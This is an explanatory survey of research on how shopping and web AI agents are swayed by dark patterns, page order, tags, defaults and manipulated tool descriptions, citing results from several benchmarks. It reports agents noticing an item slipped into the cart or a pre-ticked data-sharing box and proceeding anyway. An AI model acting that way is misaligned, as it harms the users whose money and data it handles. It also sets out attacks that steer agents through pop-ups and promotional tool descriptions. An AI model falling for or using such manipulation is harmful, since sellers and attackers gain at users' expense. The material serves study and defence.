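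A dark pattern can influence an agent only if the agent can read it, which may also explain why screenshots did not reliably protect agents. With visual input, Browser Use and WebArena fell for dark patterns more often, while DoBrowser did so less often. In DECEPTICON, GLM-4.5V fell for 45.0% of the patterns when it read only the accessibility tree and 65.0% when it saw screenshots with numbered marks. However, the test with the redrawn pop-up covers one design in one scenario, so it cannot show which changes matter in general.

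### Pop-ups, carts and totals

WebDecept, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, pairs 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptions in a simulated shop. Four are visible distractions: a pop-up, a banner, and a version of each whose wording another language model adapts to the user's request. The other three change the state of the site by redirecting a link, slipping an item into the cart, or inflating the total at checkout.

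Even the plainest prompt included a one-sentence warning that the websites might not be trustworthy, so no run was entirely undefended. The table shows the share of runs under that prompt that included an unsafe action, counting only runs that lasted long enough for the deception to appear.

| Model | Pop-up | Adapted pop-up | Banner | Adapted banner | Link, cart or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
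| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 84% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21% | 100% |

No model clicked the ordinary banner, which is easy to ignore because it does not cover the page. Pop-ups drew far more clicks, especially when the message matched the agent's task. The wording made a fairly small difference. GPT-4o clicked a promotion in 53% of runs, a fake system update in 62% and a fake error message in 53%. GPT-5.1 clicked none of the three.

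The last column combines three deceptions, and every model failed each one it reached. With the altered cart, an unsafe action means proceeding to checkout with an item the user had not requested, such as a donation. GPT-5.1 did this in every run that reached the cart and completed 53% of its purchases in that scenario. WebDecept's task completion measure still counts such purchases as successes.

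A pop-up interrupts the task, so the agent has to decide what to do with it. An item added to the cart doesn't change the obvious next step. To notice it, the agent has to compare the cart with the request, and nothing on the page prompts it to do so. Detecting the inflated total also takes some arithmetic. The redirected link is a different kind of failure because only the accessibility tree reveals it.

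Misleading information elsewhere on the page can also lead an agent to choose wrongly from an accurate menu. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had agents read a chart on a dashboard and then choose an option in a form, such as which region should receive priority. They built 140 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the chart was clear or misleading, and made sure that a careful reader could still work out the right answer from the misleading chart. Across 13 models, the success rate fell from 77.4% with the clear charts to 43.2% with the misleading ones. The models failed 689 tasks that they had solved with the clear chart, and in 616 of those cases they chose the specific wrong option that the misleading chart favoured.

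### Noticing a trick and avoiding it

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded whether agents recognised a dark pattern separately from whether they avoided it, because clicks alone do not show recognition. They counted an agent as aware if its written reasons mentioned the dark pattern or described the element as deceptive. They built 16 websites modelled on well-known shopping, social media and video sites, each with one task and one type of dark pattern. Four of the six agents ran different language models in Browser Use, and the other two were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent.

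No agent showed awareness of the trick in more than six of the 16 tasks, and most did so in three or four. Yet all six agents avoided the tricks that relied on visual emphasis, emotional language, urgency, scarcity, social proof or shaming. Often they seem to have done so by accident. GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal without mentioning it, and explained that it was choosing the first item with a reasonable price. If the shop had listed its preferred product first, the same habit could have led GPT-4o to choose it.

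Agents also sometimes noticed a manipulative element but did not correct it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. One reasoned that the box needed no attention because it was already ticked. In another task, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues infer that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection takes an extra step. All four Browser Use agents accepted the harmful default, while the two commercial products stopped and asked the user.

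This evidence is weaker than the percentages from the larger studies. Tang and colleagues report one outcome for each agent and pattern, so readers can't tell a lucky choice from a reliable one. Operator also did not show its reasons as it worked, so the researchers asked for them afterwards. Those explanations may not match what led to its actions.

Cuvin and colleagues also read their agents' reasoning and found three common ways they fail. In one, the agent does not notice the manipulation, as when a donation appeared in the cart and the agent neither removed nor mentioned it. In another, the agent notices the manipulative text but believes it, as with the air fryer and its invented former price. That agent had all the facts it needed to see that the discount gave the user nothing.

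At other times the agent spots the trick but still draws the wrong conclusion. On the double-negative question about personal data, it correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow" and stated that it did not want to allow sharing, but then answered yes.

These failures need different remedies. An agent that overlooks a donation needs to check its cart, while one that trusts a false discount needs to question the seller's claims. Neither habit would have helped with the double negative, and Cuvin and colleagues expect that kind of error to become less common only as models become more capable. The agents tested by Tang and colleagues failed in another way: they saw and understood the ticked box but did not treat it as their concern.

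### Whether more capable models are easier to steer

Cuvin and colleagues nevertheless argue that greater capability makes the problem worse, based on two series of tests. The first uses four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, all trained on the same data. Size is measured in parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The second uses Gemini 2.5 Flash with three limits on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it may generate as reasoning.

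| Model and setting | Dark pattern worked | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 43.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 72.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |

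These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives slightly lower starting points, 38.5% for Qwen and 37.6% for Gemini, but the trend is the same. OpenAI's o3 changed little, from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at high effort.

The right-hand column suggests another explanation for the rise: smaller models may get lost more often before the checkout, where they could be tricked into buying the extra item. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the dark pattern in 43.8% of runs, so it did neither in at least 44.5% of runs. Among the runs in which it completed the task, fell for the pattern, or both, the pattern worked at least 79% of the time. For the largest model, that minimum is 74%. The Gemini series is similar, with a minimum of 70% at the lowest reasoning limit and 73% at the highest. The figures therefore do not show that larger models,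 or models that reason longer, are easier to steer once they reach the dark pattern.

Longer reasoning can still do harm in a particular case, as when Gemini took the air-fryer slogan as a clue about quality. Extra reasoning could plausibly give a false claim more influence in this way, but a single pair of runs is too little to establish how common this is.

TrickyArena has the same complication, since its strongest agents were also the most deceived. Failure before reaching the trap does not fully explain this, because even among completed tasks, the dark pattern had worked on Browser Use in 77% of cases and on Agent-E in 28%. But Agent-E completed so few tasks that they were probably the easy ones, such as reading out a price, where an agent has less opportunity to do damage. Language models of similar ability can also differ considerably in how easily a page misleads them. When Ersoy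 and colleagues ran three of the agents with different models, average completion of clean tasks stayed between 65% and 69%, while susceptibility ranged from 51.3% with GPT-4o to 65.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some newer models resist dark patterns better than older ones, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable agents are easier to steer. In the same DECEPTICON software, GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the patterns and the older GPT-4o for 78.5%. GPT-5.1 ignored the WebDecept pop-ups that every other model fell for. The clearest counterexample is GPT-5.6-Luna, which completed 80.7% of the single-pattern TrickyArena tasks, more than any agent in the original study had completed even on clean pages. It fell for the dark pattern in only 29.5% of runs, and its safe completion rate was 60.2%, compared with 13% to 22% for the original six agents. Yang and colleagues used different agent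 software, so the model may not account for all of the difference.

The chart experiment supports neither side. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both solved 83.6% of the tasks with clear charts. When the charts were misleading, GPT-5.5 failed 59.0% of the tasks it had solved with clear ones, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed 41.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest score on clear charts, failed 43.5% of the tasks it had solved. Li and colleagues conclude that skill with clear charts does not reliably predict resistance to misleading ones.

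Greater capability seems to help most with tricks that an agent can see and dismiss. It does not by itself make the agent check what it is about to buy, as GPT-5.1's result with the altered cart shows. GPT-5.6-Luna's results show a similar divide. Without a defence, it fell for 17.8% of the WebDecept cases in which the benchmark specifies a safe way to finish. The redirection and inflated-total scenarios have no such specified way, and an agent passes them only by stopping without buying the flowers. For these, the figures of Yang and colleagues imply a rate of about 87%.

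## Randomised experiments on order, labels and defaults

A shop's page can influence what an AI agent buys without being deceptive. If a user asks for a nice bouquet and several of the florist's eight would do, the agent may pick one because of its position on the page. Tests on deceptive pages cannot measure this effect, because each of them has an outcome that counts as a failure. Randomised choice experiments offer the agent real alternatives and vary at random their order, their tags or which one is preselected. If the agent buys more often from the top row, the position must be the cause, since good and bad products were equally likely to appear there. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of each feature without an attacker.

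### Eight products in a grid

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The researchers took real Amazon listings for eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste, office lamps and fitness watches, and generated 500 versions of the page for each kind. In every version, they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly gave some products a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" tag or a notice that only a few remained. The agent saw a screenshot and had to choose a good product for a typical person.

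The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard method in economics that gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*ⱼ = exp(*V*ⱼ) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈)]

*V*ⱼ = row + column + tags + *a* · ln(priceⱼ) + *b* · ratingⱼ + *c* · ln(reviewsⱼ) + *θ*ⱼ

*P*ⱼ is the probability that the agent chooses product *j*, and *V*ⱼ is that product's score. Exp raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score, which makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the eight probabilities add up to 1. The row, column and tag terms are the amounts that a product's position and tags add to or subtract from its score. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights of price, star rating and number of reviews. The natural logarithm, ln, makes a 10% price rise count the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one. The last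 term, *θ*ⱼ, covers everything else about the product, such as its brand and picture.

Suppose all eight products are identical except for their positions. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and the first column adds 1.122. The second and third columns add almost nothing (0.019 and −0.013), and the bottom row and fourth column are the baselines, set at 0. The top-left product therefore scores 2.167 and the bottom-right product scores 0. The probability of choosing a product is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is 8.73 for the top-left product and 1 for the bottom-right. These values sum to 23.36 over all eight positions, so GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time (8.73 / 23.36) and the bottom-right product 4% of the time (1 / 23.36). Random choice would give each product 12.5%.

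The same calculation with the published coefficients of all three models gives the following shares.

| Place | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 12% | 27% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 12% | 23% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
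| Bottom row, column 3 | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but they favour different columns, so the best position for a product depends on the model.

### What a tag is worth

For a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" tag, which a shop uses to endorse a product, raised the rate to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to between 8% and 9%. Scarcity notices, the most common dark pattern in the survey of 11,000 shopping sites, had either no clear effect or a slightly negative one.

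The agents' bias against sponsored products would not protect a user much, because advertisers usually pay for a better position along with the "Sponsored" tag. With GPT-4.1, moving to the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 2.8 and the tag multiplies them by 0.78, so an advertiser that gets both still more than doubles its odds.

Allouah and colleagues also converted these effects into money by calculating how much a seller could raise its price without losing the sales gained from a feature. The seller could multiply its price by exp(−gain / *a*), where the gain is what the feature adds to the score and *a* is the price coefficient. For GPT-4.1, *a* is −1.612 and moving to the top row adds 1.045, so the multiplier is exp(1.045 / 1.612) = 1.91, a 91% increase. The increase is 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini. The random price changes were rarely as large as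 91% or 113%, so those two figures are partly extrapolations from smaller changes.

### Position without pictures

The position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of the eight products, such as a shop might send directly to an agent's software. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first entry even more than it had in the screenshot, with odds 7.5 times those of an identical last entry. GPT-4.1 also preferred the first entry, while Gemini preferred the third. Tags had a larger effect than in the screenshot, with "Overall Pick" raising the chance of selection for a product with a 10% chance to between 56% and 73%.

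Telling the agent not to let position influence its choice did not help much either. GPT-4.1's bonus for the top row fell from 1.076 to 0.977 and its bonus for the first column from 1.167 to 1.101, but neither change was statistically significant. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 was similar. Gemini's bonus for the top row fell by about a third.

Telling the model that the user was price-sensitive made far more difference. GPT-4.1's price coefficient went from −1.586 to −9.243, and the "Overall Pick" tag lost almost all of its effect. The model's preference for certain positions only partly faded, but it could now cost the user much less. By the formula above, being in the top row offset a price increase of about 7%, down from 97% in the same month's runs with the ordinary prompt.

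These biases can also change without notice. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the release favoured the top row. The office lamp and toilet paper chosen most often also changed, although the listings stayed the same.

### Honest edits by sellers

Sellers usually can't choose their place on the page, but they do write their own titles. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random from each category and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title to appeal to shopping agents. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales, and told it not to invent features. They then ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled layouts for both.

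The new titles raised the products' market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the product-buyer combinations showed no significant change, so most of the gain came from a few successes. The most successful edit raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. Moving a desk mat's size and material to the front of its title raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but only about 5 with Claude and 2 with Gemini.

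These titles were accurate, so they did not manipulate the menu, and a clearer title may help a buyer. But they show that a seller can gain sales by changing only its wording. Tool publishers have the same opportunity when they write their tools' descriptions.

ACES isolates a single decision. The shop has no product pages to open, and the agent cannot sort or filter the list. An agent in a real shop might open several listings and correct its first impression, or it might never scroll to the bottom row.

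### Pairs of products and 17 models

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each agent two similar products, open in separate browser tabs, and asked it to put the better one in the cart. Their software altered the pages before the agent saw them. In some trials, it added one sentence below a product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that experts recommended it. The experiment covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

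The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points for five of the models. A value of 50 means the feature made the agent 50 points more likely to choose the product. In the last column, both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
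| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Most models appeared to choose by rating first, by price if the ratings were equal, and by the added sentence if nothing else separated the products. One sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points in an ordinary comparison and by 53 when the products were otherwise equal. Order also had more effect in close comparisons, where most models favoured the product they saw second. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of its family, chose the first product nearly every time.

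The people were much less consistent, and only the added sentence had a statistically significant effect on them. With 30 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects of order, rating or price. The average for the added sentences also combines different kinds of claim. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the most effective, is a real saving if it is true, so an agent has good reason to respond to it. The most effective sentence named the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site.

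In a further test, doubling the price of one product had only a modest effect on the models' choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that small differences are enough to trigger a preference and that larger ones add little. An agent that works this way would not weigh a slightly better rating against a much higher price.

### Defaults and suggestions in a game

When an agent shops for a user, it is often unclear whether it made a mistake, because nobody knows which product the user would have liked best. A game with points removes this doubt. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapts a game that other researchers designed for people. The player sees several baskets containing unknown numbers of prizes, and each type of prize is worth a known number of points. The player can spend points to reveal how many prizes of one type a basket contains, and then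 chooses a basket. The score is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent.

One version of the game offered a default basket at the start of half the rounds. People ended up with this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini behaved like people in the rounds without the offer, but took the basket every time the game offered it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it in about 90% of rounds.

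Accepting the default was a good strategy, because it was always the basket with the most prizes overall. GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 points when it was offered the default, and people's rose from 161 to 175. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the agent is sensibly saving effort.

Suggestions were less helpful. In another version, the game picked one of six baskets at random, revealed its largest count for free and suggested it to the player. People took an early suggestion 37% of the time, while the eight models took it 62% to 99% of the time. Every model scored significantly lower than people in these rounds. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

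The study's title somewhat overstates its results. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched to it less often than people did. The study also used early models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini.

### More reasoning, different effects

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested defaults and social influence on six newer models. In a simulated grocery shop, the agents had to buy food and drink for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as bread and coffee. In the default group, the shop preselected one of the two products. In the social-influence group, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The control group saw neither.

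The researchers ran 3,600 agents, which made 21,600 choices, half with the model's reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. They alternated which product the shop promoted, so an agent that ignored the promotion would choose the promoted product half the time.

With reasoning off, agents kept the preselected product in about 92% of choices, and high reasoning lowered this to 86%. It had the opposite effect on how often agents followed the satisfaction label, raising this from about 96% of choices to 98%. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default (an odds ratio of 0.51) and raised the odds of following the label by 71%. That 71% increase corresponds to only about two percentage points because agents without reasoning already followed the label almost every time.

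The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the estimated shares of choices in which each one kept the default.

| Model | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the default 48% of the time, about what chance would give, so the default no longer influenced it. High reasoning made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-mini or either Claude model chose the default. It also strengthened the effect of the label, mainly in the smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini went from following the label 91% of the time to 99%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it every time in both settings. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference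 between smaller and larger models and treat it as tentative.

A plausible explanation is that reasoning makes an agent look for a reason for its choice. A preselected box doesn't provide one, so an agent that compares the two loaves may well choose the other one. A satisfaction label does provide a reason, and the agent is more likely to use it the longer it looks. In the DECEPTICON series, dark patterns worked more often as Gemini reasoned for longer, but the series combined many types of manipulation in one score, so its results could not show opposite effects of this kind.

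### The first offer wins

On some marketplaces, options may reach the agent one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project by Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market in which agents represent both buyers and sellers. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. It searches a directory, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

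Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer in some conditions. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 still accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third offers.

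The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses in the results about equally often. This seems to contradict ACES, where GPT-4.1 and an earlier Claude Sonnet model strongly preferred certain positions. But an ACES agent chooses directly from the list, whereas a marketplace agent uses the list to decide whom to contact and can ask for details before paying. The order effect appeared later, when the marketplace agent received offers and made its real choice.

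Customers benefited less when agents saw longer lists of search results. The researchers measured this benefit as the value of an order that met every requirement, minus its price. With 100 search results instead of three, total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a longer list gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones.

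### When a bias becomes a security weakness

A preference for the top row does no harm if the eight bouquets are equally good. It becomes a security weakness if whoever arranges the page can predict the preference and profits from a worse choice for the user. A florist that arranges its own page can exploit the preference, but an outside seller can't unless the marketplace sells positions on the page. In the simulated market, by contrast, any business could gain an advantage by replying faster, without offering better food or a lower price.

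*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates how platforms and sellers might profit from such biases. It assumes that the best position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. In ACES, by contrast, GPT-4.1 weighed ratings so heavily that an extra 0.13 of a star made up for being in the bottom row. Because the simulation assumes that position dominates agents' choices, it shows what could follow if that were true but adds no evidence that it is.

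How much a user can lose depends on how much worse an option the agent will accept. In another part of the ACES study, one of eight otherwise identical products was cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9% of trials when the discount was 1%, but in only 1% of trials when the discount was 10%. Some models' explanations for their mistakes described the lower price as a display error or a temporary discount. Such mistakes cost each user little, but a seller that wins thousands of close comparisons gains a lot.

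*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price difference a sales message can offset. GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical pairs of headphones when the difference was 10%. But an appeal to authority offset about 20%, as did the strongest claim of popularity. A scarcity message offset less than 2%, which fits the weak effect of scarcity in ACES.

An agent that trusts such labels is not necessarily at fault, however, since ratings and reviews are relevant evidence about a product. Position can also be informative, because many shops list popular or relevant products first. A preference for the top of the page might therefore be a useful habit that fails only because the experimenters shuffled the products. This objection applies particularly to the grocery experiment. The user gave no criteria, and few users would complain that the agent chose the product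 the shop described as having the most satisfied customers.

But the objection justifies the agent's trust only to the extent that the label is true, and the agent usually cannot check. In these experiments, the researchers assigned tags and recommendations to products at random, and the agents followed them anyway. On a real site, the shop or someone who has paid for reviews decides which products get them. Cherep and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. A rating that moves o3 by 78 points has more influence than such evidence justifies, and this gives sellers a strong incentive to fake ratings.

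*Magentic Marketplace* tested lies by restaurants, some of which falsely claimed awards, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and especially Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored these claims, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the restaurants that made them. The stronger models' resistance is surprising because newer models in the grocery experiment followed a satisfaction label almost every time. The customers' instructions probably explain much of the difference. An award is of little relevance to an agent that has to find a certain dish, outdoor seating and the lowest price, but an agent asked to pick its "preferred" loaf has little other information on which to base its choice.

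Further trials by Cherep and colleagues support this explanation. They gave six of their models a one-sentence description of the user. The effect of experts' recommendations almost disappeared when the description said that the user did not trust them. When it said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and largely disregarded price and rating.

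## Experiments on misleading tool lists

An agent choosing a tool from a list has less information than one choosing a bouquet from an online shop. The shop's page usually includes customer ratings and reviews, while a tool typically comes with only its publisher's text, which may not match what the code does.

In a large collection, a tool's description also affects whether the tool reaches the model. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A search program turns the user's request and every tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then passes the few tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request to the language model, which picks one. For a request to deliver roses, the program might shortlist five flower-ordering tools from a collection of 10,000. A publisher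 who words a description well can improve a tool's chances of both being shortlisted and being picked.

Some researchers have studied publishers who want agents to use their working tool more than its rivals, while others have studied attackers who want agents to call a harmful tool. Both kinds of experiment need a baseline, because models favor some tools over others even when nobody has manipulated the list.

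### Preferences among equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five real tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. They wrote 100 requests for each group and tested seven models. Each request ran five times with a different tool at the top of the list, so the researchers could separate a preference for a tool from a preference for a position. They measured bias as the distance from an even split:

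*δ* = ½ · (|*P*₁ − 1/*K*| + |*P*₂ − 1/*K*| + … + |*P*ₖ − 1/*K*|)

*K* is the number of tools, here five, and each *P* is the share of choices that went to one tool. The score is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make all the shares equal. A model that spread its choices evenly would score 0, and one that always chose the same tool would score 0.8.

The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for bias towards particular tools. A model would score 0.37 if it gave one tool 57% of its choices and divided the rest equally among the other four. Bias towards positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and tended to be strongest where no tool stood out. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured the same tools. A publisher favoured by one of these models is therefore likely to be favoured by the others too.

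The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, but the comparison covered only 50 tools, which differed in many other ways. Changing the text directly had clearer effects. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group shifted about a third of Gemini's choices on average.

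Training can also make a model prefer a particular tool. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text full of references to one language-detection tool. The tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a second model list the tools that could do the job, then chose one at random. The second model almost never included an unsuitable tool and kept 89% of the suitable ones. The method greatly reduced GPT-4.1 mini's bias, but it would be less useful against a harmful tool with a plausible description, which would still get an equal share of the calls.

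### Publishers who want more custom

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and changed the description of one. They tested each of 258 requests with the tools in both orders. Order had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

The table shows how often two models correctly used the tool with the altered description and the tool with the original description. Each model's two figures need not add up to 100%, because a model could use both tools or fail to use either correctly.

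| Change to the description | GPT-4.1: altered, original | Qwen2.5-7B: altered, original |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported praise and a recommendation to use the tool | 78%, 11% | 67%, 9% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 80%, 19% | 48%, 27% |
| Claim that a famous company developed it | 67%, 47% | 37%, 38% |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 58%, 45% | 38%, 38% |
| Usage example | 47%, 42% | 47%, 29% |
| Several of these together | 76%, 6% | 70%, 6% |

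Usage examples are legitimate, and the Model Context Protocol recommends them, so honest publishers can also gain from improving their descriptions. The other changes add claims that the model cannot check.

A larger round with ten models confirmed that unsupported praise strongly influences which tool models use. On average, the models correctly used the praised tool in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the praised tool in 87.2% of cases and almost never used the original. Combining claims was less reliable, since o4-mini used the tool with the combined changes in only 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%.

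The tools in these tests were identical, which probably makes the effects larger than they would be between tools of visibly different quality. Similarly, the sales messages in Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiments influenced GPT-5 far more when ratings and prices were equal. Choosing the praised tool does the user no harm if the tools are identical, but the same wording could also promote a tool that is slower, more expensive or deceptive.

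In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which a publisher who charges for a tool manipulates its server to get more paid calls. They took eight kinds of MCP server, including weather, web search and news, and put one manipulated server beside five rivals with the same function. Five models handled ten requests for each kind. An even split would give the manipulated server 16.7% of the choices. When its description openly praised it, it received 100% in almost every setting.

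Reviewers can easily notice open praise, so the researchers also tried four subtler styles of advertising: appeals to authority, appeals to emotion, exaggeration and indirect suggestion. Averaged over the four, the manipulated server's share was 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. Appeals to authority worked best overall, with a share of at least 95% on every model except GPT-4o.

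These averages are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues calculated the 16.7% baseline by assuming that the model had no preferences of its own, which the *BiasBusters* results make unlikely. Many of their results for a single server were also exactly 0% or 100%. For example, DeepSeek chose the search server all ten times when the server's description appealed to authority and never when it appealed to emotion. Because the ten requests were similar, ten identical choices are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

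Wang and colleagues also asked five language models to flag suspicious tool descriptions. The models flagged 37.5% of the openly boastful descriptions and 10% of the unaltered ones, but at most 5% of the refined advertising. Such a filter would therefore have penalised honest publishers more often than subtle manipulators.

In one test, six of eight servers that tell the time had manipulated names or descriptions. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose one of the two plain servers every time, and their stated reason was that it was the most straightforward. GPT-4o and Qwen3 always chose a manipulated one. The test covered only time servers, but if the result holds for other kinds of tool, manipulation may become somewhat less effective as more publishers use it.

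In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the baseline using six models and ten tasks, with five suitable tools and 100 requests per task, and shuffled the order of the tools. They then tested two manipulations, one that added the same set of sales claims to every target tool and one that used a language model to write a new name and description for each. They also tested a defence in which the agent's own model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing.

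| Model | Unaltered | Tailored text | Tailored text, with defence | Fixed claims | Fixed claims, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |

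The fixed claims worked better than the tailored text on five of the six models, but neutral rewriting removed much more of their effect than it did of the tailored text's. One likely reason is that the defence left the tools' names unchanged, and the tailored tools had new names as well as new descriptions. When the manipulator could adapt the text to the defence, the target tool's share rose again, to between 34% and 68%.

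Sneh and colleagues also found drastically different selection rates for two identical tools whose names differed only in ending with "1" or "2". Faghih and colleagues numbered their tools in the same way, so part of the preference they found for the first tool may have been a preference for the number 1.

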